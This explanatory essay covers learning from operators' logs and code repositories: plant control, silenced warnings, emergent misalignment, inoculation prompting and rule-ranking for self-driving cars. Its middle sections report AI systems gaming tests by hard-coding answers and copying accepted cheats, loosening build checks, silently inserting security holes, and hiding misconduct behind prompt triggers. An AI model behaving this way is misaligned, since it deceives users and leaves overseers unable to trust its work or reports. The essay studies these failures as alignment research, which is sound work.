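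Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why working practice tends to drift towards accidents. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, which mark the limits of financial survival, bearable workload and safety. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. People notice costs and workload every day, but they may not discover where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Several layers of protection can make it harder to find, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold.

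The Texas City refinery faced pressures of this kind. After BP's London executives called for a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999, the refinery reduced its operator training. Supervisors and operators could mark a step "not applicable" and do the work another way without analysing the risk, yet managers certified the procedures as up to date every year.

In Vaughan's case, NASA's engineers examined the damaged seals and accepted them. Engineers and supervisors at Texas City, however, told the CSB that they were unaware of the deviations, although managers had access to the computer records. Operators already had the habit when those records were made, so the records don't show how it developed.

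Drift in operators' habits makes it hard to choose training data, because recent logs may contain riskier practices, while older logs may describe equipment that has since changed.

### Learning to run a plant from its logs

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, which advised the operators of coal-fired power stations. The researchers trained it on one to two years of logs from each plant, with readings from more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. They merged similar readings and kept one record for every 20 to 30 seconds, which typically gave one to two million records. They left out very old data because equipment wears and changes.

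The developers first trained a neural network on the log to predict how the boiler would respond to each action. They then trained a policy on a mixture of real records and predictions from this simulator. The reward gave 80% of its weight to burning coal efficiently and 20% to reducing nitrogen oxides. Separate penalties applied if the policy broke limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature.

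The simulator could be badly wrong about situations unlike any in the log, so Zhan and colleagues discarded predictions that changed a lot when they altered the input slightly. For the remaining predictions, they reduced the reward if the situation was unusual:

$$r' = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,\max(0,\; l - d)}$$

- $r$ is the reward that the simulator predicts, and $r'$ is the reduced reward used in training.
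- $d$ measures how common the combination of state and action is in the log, on a logarithmic scale.
- $l$ is the threshold below which a combination counts as unusual.
- $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how severe the reduction is.

If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and a combination falls two units below the threshold, the policy gets half the predicted reward. If the combination is above the threshold, the policy gets the full predicted reward, even if the combination is dangerous in a way the log has never shown.

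Four Chinese power stations adopted the system, with human operators carrying out its recommendations. In tests at one of them, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52% in about an hour. Each test lasted 60 to 90 minutes, which is far too short to detect a rare danger.

Zhan and colleagues planned to retrain the system every few months on new data. This would let it adapt to worn equipment, but it could also shift the policy to match any drift in how people ran the plant. The new data would also partly reflect the system's own advice, so if operators had followed a risky recommendation without harm, it would appear in the training data as normal practice.

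More recent systems differ in how much they depend on operators' logs:

- *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column. Its developers trained it on historical plant data and then tuned it further online.
- *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14% to 21% from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre.
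- The chemical company Evonik, in *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), describes a system already in use in Germany and Belgium that recommends operating conditions. Its models learned mostly from simulations, and operators make the final decision. In its first uses it cut steam consumption by about 6%.
- Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a live trial at a petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi, where AI agents act on operators' behalf to correct abnormal conditions. Honeywell says the platform lets less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, but it doesn't say whether the agents learned from veterans' logs.

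Learned control has also run for several years in car manufacturing. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) covers ten production lines, some in operation since 2023, and reports no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers. As with the 18 startups, the value of this record depends on how many chances for an accident there were.

That system's developers also found that operators reject unfamiliar advice. The developers normally score a policy lower if it makes large changes to set points. When they removed this penalty at one site for six months, operators overrode 23% of the policies, even though every policy had met its targets for accuracy and quality. Those overrides may reflect sound knowledge or mere habit, but a developer who wants operators to accept a system has a reason to keep its advice close to what operators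 already do.

### Why a cautious learner keeps the habit

In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) set out to train a controller for plant startups on the logs of experienced operators, many of whom are retiring. They trained one model to estimate the long-term reward of each action, and another to recognise the combinations of states and actions that past startups covered. At each step, the controller chooses the action with the best estimated reward, minus penalties for departing from those combinations or moving the controls too abruptly. In two case studies, it did better on average than the best startup in the historical data.

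The penalty for unfamiliar actions guards against the extrapolation error that offline learners are prone to, but Durkin and colleagues also treat the range of past operation as a "safe operating envelope". At Texas City, an overfilled tower was well within the range of past operation. Durkin and colleagues note that operators sometimes overshoot set points to speed up a change of product, which risks breaking safety limits, so logs of product changes may contain similar habits.

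A standard method called implicit Q-learning, which they used for comparison, shows how a learner can even strengthen a habit. Its last step imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those it rates highly. For a single situation, the resulting policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

- $\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)$ is the share of times that operators took action $a$ in state $s$.
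- $A(s,a)$ is how much better the learner rates that action than its benchmark for the situation.
- $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the learner favours highly rated actions.
- $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)$ is the new policy's probability of taking the action. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a developer had trained such a system on the 18 startups before the explosion, and treated overfilling and staying in range as the only two actions. With $\beta$ at zero, the system overfills 78% of the time, as the operators did. If $\beta$ is 1 and the system rates overfilling one unit higher than staying in range because the level swings less, it overfills 90% of the time. An option that no operator had tried, such as stopping the feed until someone cleaned the gauge, has a recorded share of zero, so the system never chooses it,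 however good it is.

As with early clones of pilots, training can remove an operator's random slips while keeping the habits that the whole crew shares. A more cautious setting doesn't remove these habits, because it keeps the system closer to the actions in the log, which include them. It only protects against unknown dangers in actions that aren't in the log.

Software that looks for unusual behaviour may have the same weakness. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a press release from September 2026, describes models that learn a plant's normal pattern across thousands of measurements and flag departures from it. Only one of the 19 Texas City startups kept both level and pressure within their limits, so a detector trained only on those startups might have flagged that one as unusual.

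### Whether near misses, alarms and simulators can fill the gap

Developers can estimate the risk of an explosion from less serious events that can lead to one. For example, an explosion might require a release of vapour and then a spark. If one startup in ten releases vapour and one release in a hundred ignites, the risk is 1 in 1,000 per startup. A log of 18 startups is too short to measure that risk directly, but it would probably include at least one release, and developers could use records from other plants to estimate how often releases ignite.

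Texas City had many such warnings. In two startups after the beginning of 2003, the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened and released vapour. The CSB also found eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving the drum and stack that later released the liquid. Six produced a cloud of flammable vapour at or near ground level, and two involved fires. The refinery investigated only three of the eight.

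Records from the wider industry were even more informative. The distillation expert Henry Kister had analysed 900 tower malfunctions and found that trouble most often started at the base of the tower. Half of the malfunctions there involved a high liquid level. A developer who knew this could have penalised high levels even if the local log contained no accidents.

But a system can learn from near misses only if someone has defined them as bad. A system rewarded for quick startups would earn its reward even if a startup released vapour. Penalties for breaking safety limits, like those in DeepThermal, can fix this if the limits are right. BP's documents set no upper limit for the level in this tower and gave its pressure limit as 70 pounds per square inch, when the correct figure was 40. A developer who based penalties on those documents would have copied both faults.

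Alarms are less useful as warnings when they sound during normal work. The high-level alarm sounded during most startups at Texas City, so a learner would probably have associated it with success. The backup alarm could have added information, but it was broken.

Simulators offer more because they can show accidents that have never happened. Evonik simulated more than a million operating scenarios because historical data covers only a fraction of a plant's possible states. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) proposes testing each control move in a detailed simulation before applying it to the plant. Developers can also simulate clumsy operation without endangering anyone. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) used data from controllers with random settings to train policies for a simulated chemical reactor. The learned control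 remained stable in every scenario tested when an added step corrected its actions.

Even a simple physical model could have exposed the danger at Texas City. A tower that takes in liquid for three hours and lets none out must be filling up, whatever its level instrument shows. The control system didn't calculate the difference between the flows in and out, and it displayed them on separate screens.

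This works only if the simulator is based on physics or on data that includes failures. A simulator trained on the plant's log has no examples of a flooded tower, so its predictions there are guesses, and filters like DeepThermal's would rightly treat them as unreliable. Engineers also have to think of the right scenario. The Texas City disaster combined a false level reading, a silent alarm, a dirty gauge, a misunderstood instruction and occupied trailers nearby. A simulation with working instruments might have shown an operator noticing the rising level in time.

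### When a deviation protects the plant

Enforcing the written level would not have fully solved the problem either, because the procedure gave operators no method for handling the swings that threatened the furnace. A system that held the tower at 50% might have removed the operators' protection without replacing it. We can't tell from the log how serious that danger was, since only four of the earlier startups stayed within the instrument's range. Even if none of those four damaged the furnace, the risk could still be as high as 53% by the same calculation as before. It would have been better to find out why the level swung and to fit an instrument that could measure the whole range operators used.

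Workers have also bent the rules to limit a disaster already under way. After the tsunami of March 2011 knocked out cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, had seawater pumped towards the Unit 1 reactor. A senior executive at TEPCO, the plant's owner, told him to stop because the prime minister's office had not yet approved it. Yoshida announced over a video link that he was stopping, but he had quietly told his staff to continue.

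The manager disobeyed an order, not a written procedure, but a developer would want a system to learn his kind of reasoning, since an overheating reactor needs water. How much harm he prevented is uncertain, because TEPCO later found that some of the water had leaked into other pipes before reaching the reactor. The company first reported that the pumping had stopped for 55 minutes and didn't correct the account until more than two months later, so a system trained on the original version would have learned that he obeyed.

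## Code repositories: recorded shortcuts and whether they spread to other conduct

Programmers keep their code in a *repository*, which stores every change, called a *commit*, with its author, date and usually a short message. A repository is unusual among work logs because a programmer can write the reason for a shortcut next to it, in a comment that the computer ignores when it runs the code. Developers train code-writing models on repositories, so the models learn from shortcuts as well as careful work. Some researchers worry that a model trained on one kind of rule-breaking will start to break other rules.

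### Shortcuts that repositories record

Four kinds of shortcut are common enough to have names:

- *Silenced warnings.* A static analyser is a program that reads code without running it and reports likely mistakes. A programmer can add a comment that tells it to ignore a warning in one line, one function or a whole file.
- *Skipped tests.* A marker in the test file makes the computer pass over a test, often because the test fails.
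- *Bypassed checks.* Pre-commit checks run on the programmer's own computer. Git, the program behind most repositories, has an option to skip them, and the commit doesn't show that anyone used it. Other checks run on a server when someone proposes a change, and there the website GitHub stores the results. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) uses those results to examine how often developers accept AI-written changes despite failed checks.
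- *Admitted stopgaps.* The programmer writes in a comment that the code is temporary or incomplete. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. *Technical debt* is a choice that saves time now and makes the code more expensive to maintain later.

Silenced warnings are the easiest of these shortcuts to count. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 7,357 comments that silence warnings in 46 popular Python projects, about one for every 900 lines of code. In the ten projects they studied most closely, 50.8% of the comments no longer did anything, for instance because someone had fixed the code or the analyser had renamed the warning. A model that learns from these comments may silence warnings that don't exist.

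Whether a programmer was right to silence a warning depends partly on whether the warning was accurate. Hu and colleagues studied why programmers had silenced or decided not to fix 446 warnings, some from the Python projects and some from student projects. False alarms accounted for 34% of the reasons and a badly configured analyser for 21%. In another 27%, the programmers agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it, mostly because their project followed a different convention. Only 7% of the reasons were that the fix seemed too much work for too little benefit.

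Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, reached a less flattering result for Java projects. They read the code behind two samples of silenced warnings, about 700 in all, and judged that only 4% to 5% were false alarms. Between 27% and 34% were real problems that the programmers had put off. In the rest, the code matched the warning but didn't need changing, often because the analyser relied on an assumption that was wrong for that program. Part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues probably comes from definitions, since a warning based on a wrong assumption could easily count as a false alarm.

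In both studies, most silenced warnings hid nothing that needed fixing. That is a better record than doctors had when they departed from the warfarin guideline, although the stakes are usually much lower when a warning is silenced.

A comment that silences a code analyser's warning can hide later mistakes by other people. Hu and colleagues found 59 comments that had probably hidden warnings nobody meant to silence. One, near the top of a file, originally covered three warnings and later hid 56 more, some over 1,600 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, someone else made the later change and may not have known that the first programmer's shortcut had stopped the analyser from checking for that mistake.

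### When the code gives a reason

Programmers who silence a warning with a comment often name the warning, but they don't have to give a reason. The analysers that Liargkovas and colleagues studied have a separate field for a justification. Programmers can also give the reason in the commit message or the code review discussion.

Programmers tend to explain more when they admit a stopgap. *TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments in which programmers admitted a stopgap and mentioned AI-written code. The study takes its title from one that reads "TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created". In 34 of the comments, the programmer was unsure whether the generated code was complete or correct, and in 22 the programmer blamed it for errors or unstable behaviour. Seventeen concerned missing or inadequate tests. A system that has to learn when a shortcut is acceptable can learn far more from such a comment than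 from a nurse's note that a barcode would not scan.

But a programmer can sincerely give a wrong reason. In about 7% of the reasons that Hu and colleagues collected, the analyser had found a real problem but described it so badly that the programmer thought no fix was necessary. An explanation written at the time would have repeated the misunderstanding. A reason can also become outdated, as half the silencing comments had, and a model can't tell this from the comment alone. The comments also come only from people who chose to admit a shortcut, so a repository with few of them may have programmers who take few shortcuts or programmers who don't record them.

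### What code models reproduce

In 2021, for their paper *Asleep at the Keyboard*, Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, on tasks where a careless answer would create a security hole. According to the summary in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), about 40% of the programs contained serious vulnerabilities. Copilot's model had learned from public code, which contains the same mistakes.

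Liu and colleagues identified 302,600 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 repositories and ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems the researchers could trace were still present in the latest version. The tools removed slightly more maintenance problems than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

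The most common problem was broad exception handling, a shortcut in which the program catches every possible error, including unforeseen ones, and often carries on. In one case Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote code for the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that ignored any failure to load a file. Someone fixed it within hours. Human programmers take the same shortcut, and Hu and colleagues found 99 leftover comments silencing warnings about it in their ten projects. The models may well have learned it from people, though neither study traces it to the training data.

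These figures don't show that AI tools write worse code than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents, AI systems that edit a repository, run its tests and propose changes themselves. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from human programmers.

Liu and colleagues also left out test files and configuration files, so their study could not detect skipped tests or loosened checks. Other studies give only glimpses of these:

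- *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's change that broke the build, the process that turns code into a working program. The revision reduced the number of automatic style checks and let the build continue when they failed, as a temporary fix. Of 214 revisions to agents' work, 35 concerned tests, and the added tests often covered failures that the agent's version had not addressed.
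- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a finding that 36% of agents' commits added or changed *mocks*, compared with 26% of people's. A mock stands in for a real component during a test. Mocks are normal practice, but a test that relies on them can pass when the real component would fail.
- *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) lists a study of 525 comments in which coding agents admitted stopgaps of their own, so the agents have reproduced that habit too.

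### Insecure code and misconduct elsewhere

A model might also learn something more general from shortcuts, for example that it need not care about the person it works for. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole. The user had not asked for the hole, and the assistant did not warn them about it.

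The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They often measure it by asking eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counting the answers that are harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were of this kind, rising to 65% when the questions came in a format that resembled coding work.

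Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither control produced the broad misconduct.

The code in the teaching control was identical, so insecure code alone cannot cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention matters. An assistant that inserts a security hole into someone's program without saying so seems malicious, whereas one that writes the same hole for a teacher is being helpful. In behavioural cloning terms, the reason for the act was part of the recorded state, and the model learned a different policy because of it.

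The later retest by Dubiński and colleagues weakens this result a little. They trained GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on the teaching data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials for "legitimate purposes only". Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%. Stating a good reason during training therefore prevents most of the broad misconduct, but in some models a little still appears when the prompt mentions that reason.

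### Inoculation prompting

The teaching control suggests that developers who can't clean their data could instead rewrite the requests so that they account for the bad behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in separate October 2025 papers, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

One of the experiments by Wichers and colleagues concerned hard-coding. The model receives a programming task and one test, and the recorded answer simply returns the value that the test expects. It passes that test and fails on almost any other input. Their procedure is as follows:

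1. Collect the requests and recorded answers, and identify the unwanted behaviour, here hard-coding.
2. Write several instructions that ask for this behaviour and try them on the model before training. Choose the one that produces the most of it.
3. Add the instruction to every request in the training data and leave the answers alone. One instruction demanded code that would "only work on the provided test case".
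4. Fine-tune the model on the altered data in the usual way.
5. Leave the instruction out when the model goes into use. Developers can also add the opposite one, such as a request for a general solution.

Tan and colleagues propose that this works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less to change. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose the model chooses between whole answers by giving each one a score and converting the scores into probabilities. The strength with which training raises the score of the recorded answer is then

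$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

- $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the recorded answer.
- $z$ is the score behind that probability.

If a model would hard-code an answer only 1% of the time, training's push toward hard-coding is 0.99. If the instruction raises that rate to 60%, the push falls to 0.4. The model also learns to hard-code when asked, so training is less likely to make it do so unasked.

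Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, only on hard-coded answers. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly after training than before. Instructions unrelated to hard-coding worked much worse. The method can also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" at the start of an instruction made the instruction much less effective.

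Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training data. The broad misconduct nearly disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, possibly because the instruction described malice in general rather than security holes. A developer who wants to remove a particular shortcut may have to name that shortcut in the instruction.

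Naming the shortcut is a problem with real repositories because most silenced warnings in them are harmless. If a developer added "silence warnings whenever you like" to every example, the trained model might stop silencing false alarms as well. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of ability when they inoculated against behaviour that the data didn't contain, but they did not test behaviour that is right in some cases and wrong in others. To inoculate only against the bad cases, a developer would first have to identify them.

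### Misconduct that returns in familiar contexts

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misconduct without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with various *system prompts*, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misconduct back, which the researchers call *conditional misalignment*. The same prompts did not cause misconduct in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

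The same thing happened when the researchers diluted the bad data, which is closer to the situation in a repository. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the ordinary questions. When the system prompt required answers in a Python template, the rate was 22.3%. Even with only 5% insecure code, this prompt could still trigger some misconduct. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, reducing the rate with the template to 0.41%, but that was still about ten times the rate without the template.

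A tester who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to think of the right trigger. The trigger may be easy to guess for a coding model that learned from flawed repositories, because users routinely give it prompts that resemble its training data. A chat-style safety test could then miss misconduct that appears in coding tasks.

Inoculation can still be useful despite these results. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that it reduced broad misconduct by 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. The models that had learned to cheat were trained on their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and both seem to make inoculation work better. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give deliberately false answers on request, the original instruction later triggered misconduct in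 21.6% of answers if the training examples came from another model, and in 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% without reasoning in the training data and 3.1% with it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine unsafe behaviour more firmly to the context in which it was trained. Before fine-tuning, they taught a model that unsafe behaviour belonged to a special context marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word. On subjects other than the advice, misaligned answers fell from 41% to 17%. But ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Prompts that resembled the training prompts also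 brought back some of the misconduct.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A coding agent can also pick up a shortcut without training, by reading what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code that treated their inputs as special cases. An agent that could not complete the task was to write "ABORT" and explain why. Cheating here was a workaround in the strict sense, because the faulty test made it impossible to pass honestly, but the agents were allowed to abort instead.

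In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed them, so cheating code could be labelled accepted and honest code rejected. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

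| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

In the first round, when the shared file was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence.

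Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which fits the drop in cheating when only the label changed. A teammate's cheat also shows the agent something that works when every honest solution has failed, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Both explanations are probably true, and both apply to people. A new member of a road crew, for example, learns shortcuts from experienced workers and also learns that nobody objects to them.

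Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat on later work, but mainly within the same conversation. After solving one problem with an accepted cheat visible in the shared file, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file both times. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%).

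Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could read the work of six neighbours, with no labels and one planted cheater. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

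Warnings were much less effective once a cheat was labeled as accepted in the record. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had this label, but only 20% did when it had no label. A reviewer who wants to stop a shortcut from spreading should therefore object before the team accepts it.

Models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread when agents share their work. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They do not show whether an accepted cheat that ends up in training data would have a lasting effect. In a repository, merging code is the equivalent of labeling it accepted, and developers often treat merged code as good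 enough to train on.

### Whether well-meant shortcuts would have the same effect

Every answer in the insecure-code dataset harmed a user who had asked for honest help. Most repository shortcuts harm nobody, and some come with a reason, which makes them more like the teaching control. Code models have already learned from large amounts of public code, including its shortcuts, and models such as GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers before fine-tuning on insecure code. This is only partly reassuring because their developers also gave them safety training, which can leave in place misconduct that appears only under certain conditions.

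The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect. This suggests that a dataset can cause misalignment without containing anything malicious. A model might likewise infer carelessness from thousands of warnings silenced without explanation, even if each programmer had a good reason.

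None of these studies trained a model on experts' real shortcuts and then looked for misconduct elsewhere, so it is possible but unproven that well-meant shortcuts lead to general misconduct. On present evidence, the more immediate danger is that a model may repeat a shortcut in code where it isn't safe, or treat a team's past acceptance of a shortcut as permission to use it again.

An experiment could settle much of this by extending the design of Betley and colleagues to real commits. Researchers would collect shortcuts from repositories and ask experienced programmers from outside each project to sort them into justified and unjustified. They would then fine-tune copies of one model on four datasets of equal size:

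- justified shortcuts, with the true reason in a comment;
- the same shortcuts without the comment;
- unjustified shortcuts without a comment;
- commits that fixed the same kinds of problem properly.

The researchers would give each model new coding tasks where the shortcut is wrong, a faulty test like Vaid's, and tasks outside programming that have a written rule, such as checking a patient's identity before recording a dose. They would present each of these both in ordinary wording and in a commit-like format.

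If the models trained on justified shortcuts behaved well only when the comments were present, the harm would come from leaving out the reasons, and developers should keep comments and review threads in the training data. If they behaved equally well without comments, and only the unjustified shortcuts caused trouble, separating justified shortcuts from unjustified ones would matter more than including explanations. If all three shortcut datasets led to more rule-breaking outside programming than the proper fixes did, even justified shortcuts would be risky to copy.

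The tests would have to be large. The model that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template. In a test that asked eight questions a hundred times each, that model would give about three misaligned answers out of 800. A model with half that rate would give one or two, so the test could not reliably tell them apart.

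## Making the system follow the written rule

A developer who can't tell justified shortcuts from bad ones could make the system follow the written rule instead of teaching it any deviations. An *action filter* does this by blocking forbidden actions before the system takes them. A *reward for compliance* gives the system points during training for following the rules. A *rulebook* ranks the rules so the system can work out which one to set aside when it can't follow them all.

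### Blocking forbidden actions

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of work on law-abiding cars, describes a filter built by Han and colleagues. The software identifies the type of scene from camera images, looks up the traffic rules that apply there, and removes every manoeuvre that would break one. The planner chooses from the rest. In a no-passing zone, for example, it cannot choose to change lanes to overtake.

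A developer can put such a filter on top of a policy that copies drivers. At the stopped truck, where the clone sometimes crossed the double yellow line, the filter would make the car wait every time. It would not change habits that no rule covers.

Other systems check the finished plan with a *run-time monitor*, which compares the planned path with the rules and rejects it, or brakes, if it finds a violation. Rizaldi and colleagues proved mathematically that their checking software was correct. The proof covers the logic but not the sensors, so such a monitor would still approve an illegal turn if the cameras had missed the sign.

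Writing out every rule by hand is slow, so Cai and colleagues tried having a language model read the law as the car drives. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, their system retrieves the relevant law and the model concludes that the car should stop. Manas and colleagues warn that such a model may invent rules or misread exceptions.

A strict filter also leaves the system with no options when every available action breaks some rule. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks into the car's lane. The car cannot simultaneously avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed.

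### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy designed rulebooks for such conflicts, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook consists of a set of rules, an order of priority among them, and a violation score for each rule. The score is zero if the car complies and grows as the violation gets worse. For a speed limit, it could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit.

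The rulebook then ranks possible outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one:

$$x \preceq y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' \succ r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

- $x$ and $y$ are two possible outcomes, each including the paths of the car and everyone around it.
- $r(x)$ is the violation score of outcome $x$ under rule $r$.
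- $r' \succ r$ means that rule $r'$ has higher priority than rule $r$.
- $x \preceq y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$.

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. The car swerves if the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, but with the reverse ranking it stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

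Nobody would choose the reversed order, but the stopped truck is a harder case because the car can avoid a collision by waiting. Suppose the courier needs five minutes, and the car would have to cross the line by six feet to pass. As before, it needs six seconds of clear road. It has about 11 seconds on the straight road and 3.4 at the blind bend.

| Choice | Seconds short of a safe gap | Feet over the line | Seconds of delay |
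|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, wait | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Straight road, cross | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Blind bend, wait | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Blind bend, cross | 2.6 | 6 | 0 |

With the order *safe gap, line, delay*, the car waits behind both trucks. On the straight road, waiting and crossing tie on the safe gap, so the line decides. With the order *safe gap, delay, line*, delay breaks that tie and the car crosses. It still waits at the bend, so it matches the careful driver in both places.

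This approach works only because the developer already knew that the length of clear road mattered and wrote a rule about it. The order also allows no trade-offs. A car that ranks delay above the line will cross it to save a single second, even if the truck is about to move off, while a car that ranks the line above delay would wait all day. If the top rule were to minimise the risk of a collision, with no level that counted as safe enough, the car would also stay behind the truck, because crossing the line adds a tiny risk even when the road is empty.

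A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues at first did not rank staying in lane against keeping well clear of a stationary vehicle, then planned paths with each order. The car stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher.

Another of their tests shows how much the order of priorities can matter. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by someone else, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though it would crash at a higher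 speed.

Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not set priorities like these, and that the ones concerning safety and liability belong in national or global regulations after public debate. NuTonomy's own software had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that it would take about 200 to cover all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals. Ranking those pair by pair would take 19,900 comparisons. The researchers suggest sorting them into a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to compare.

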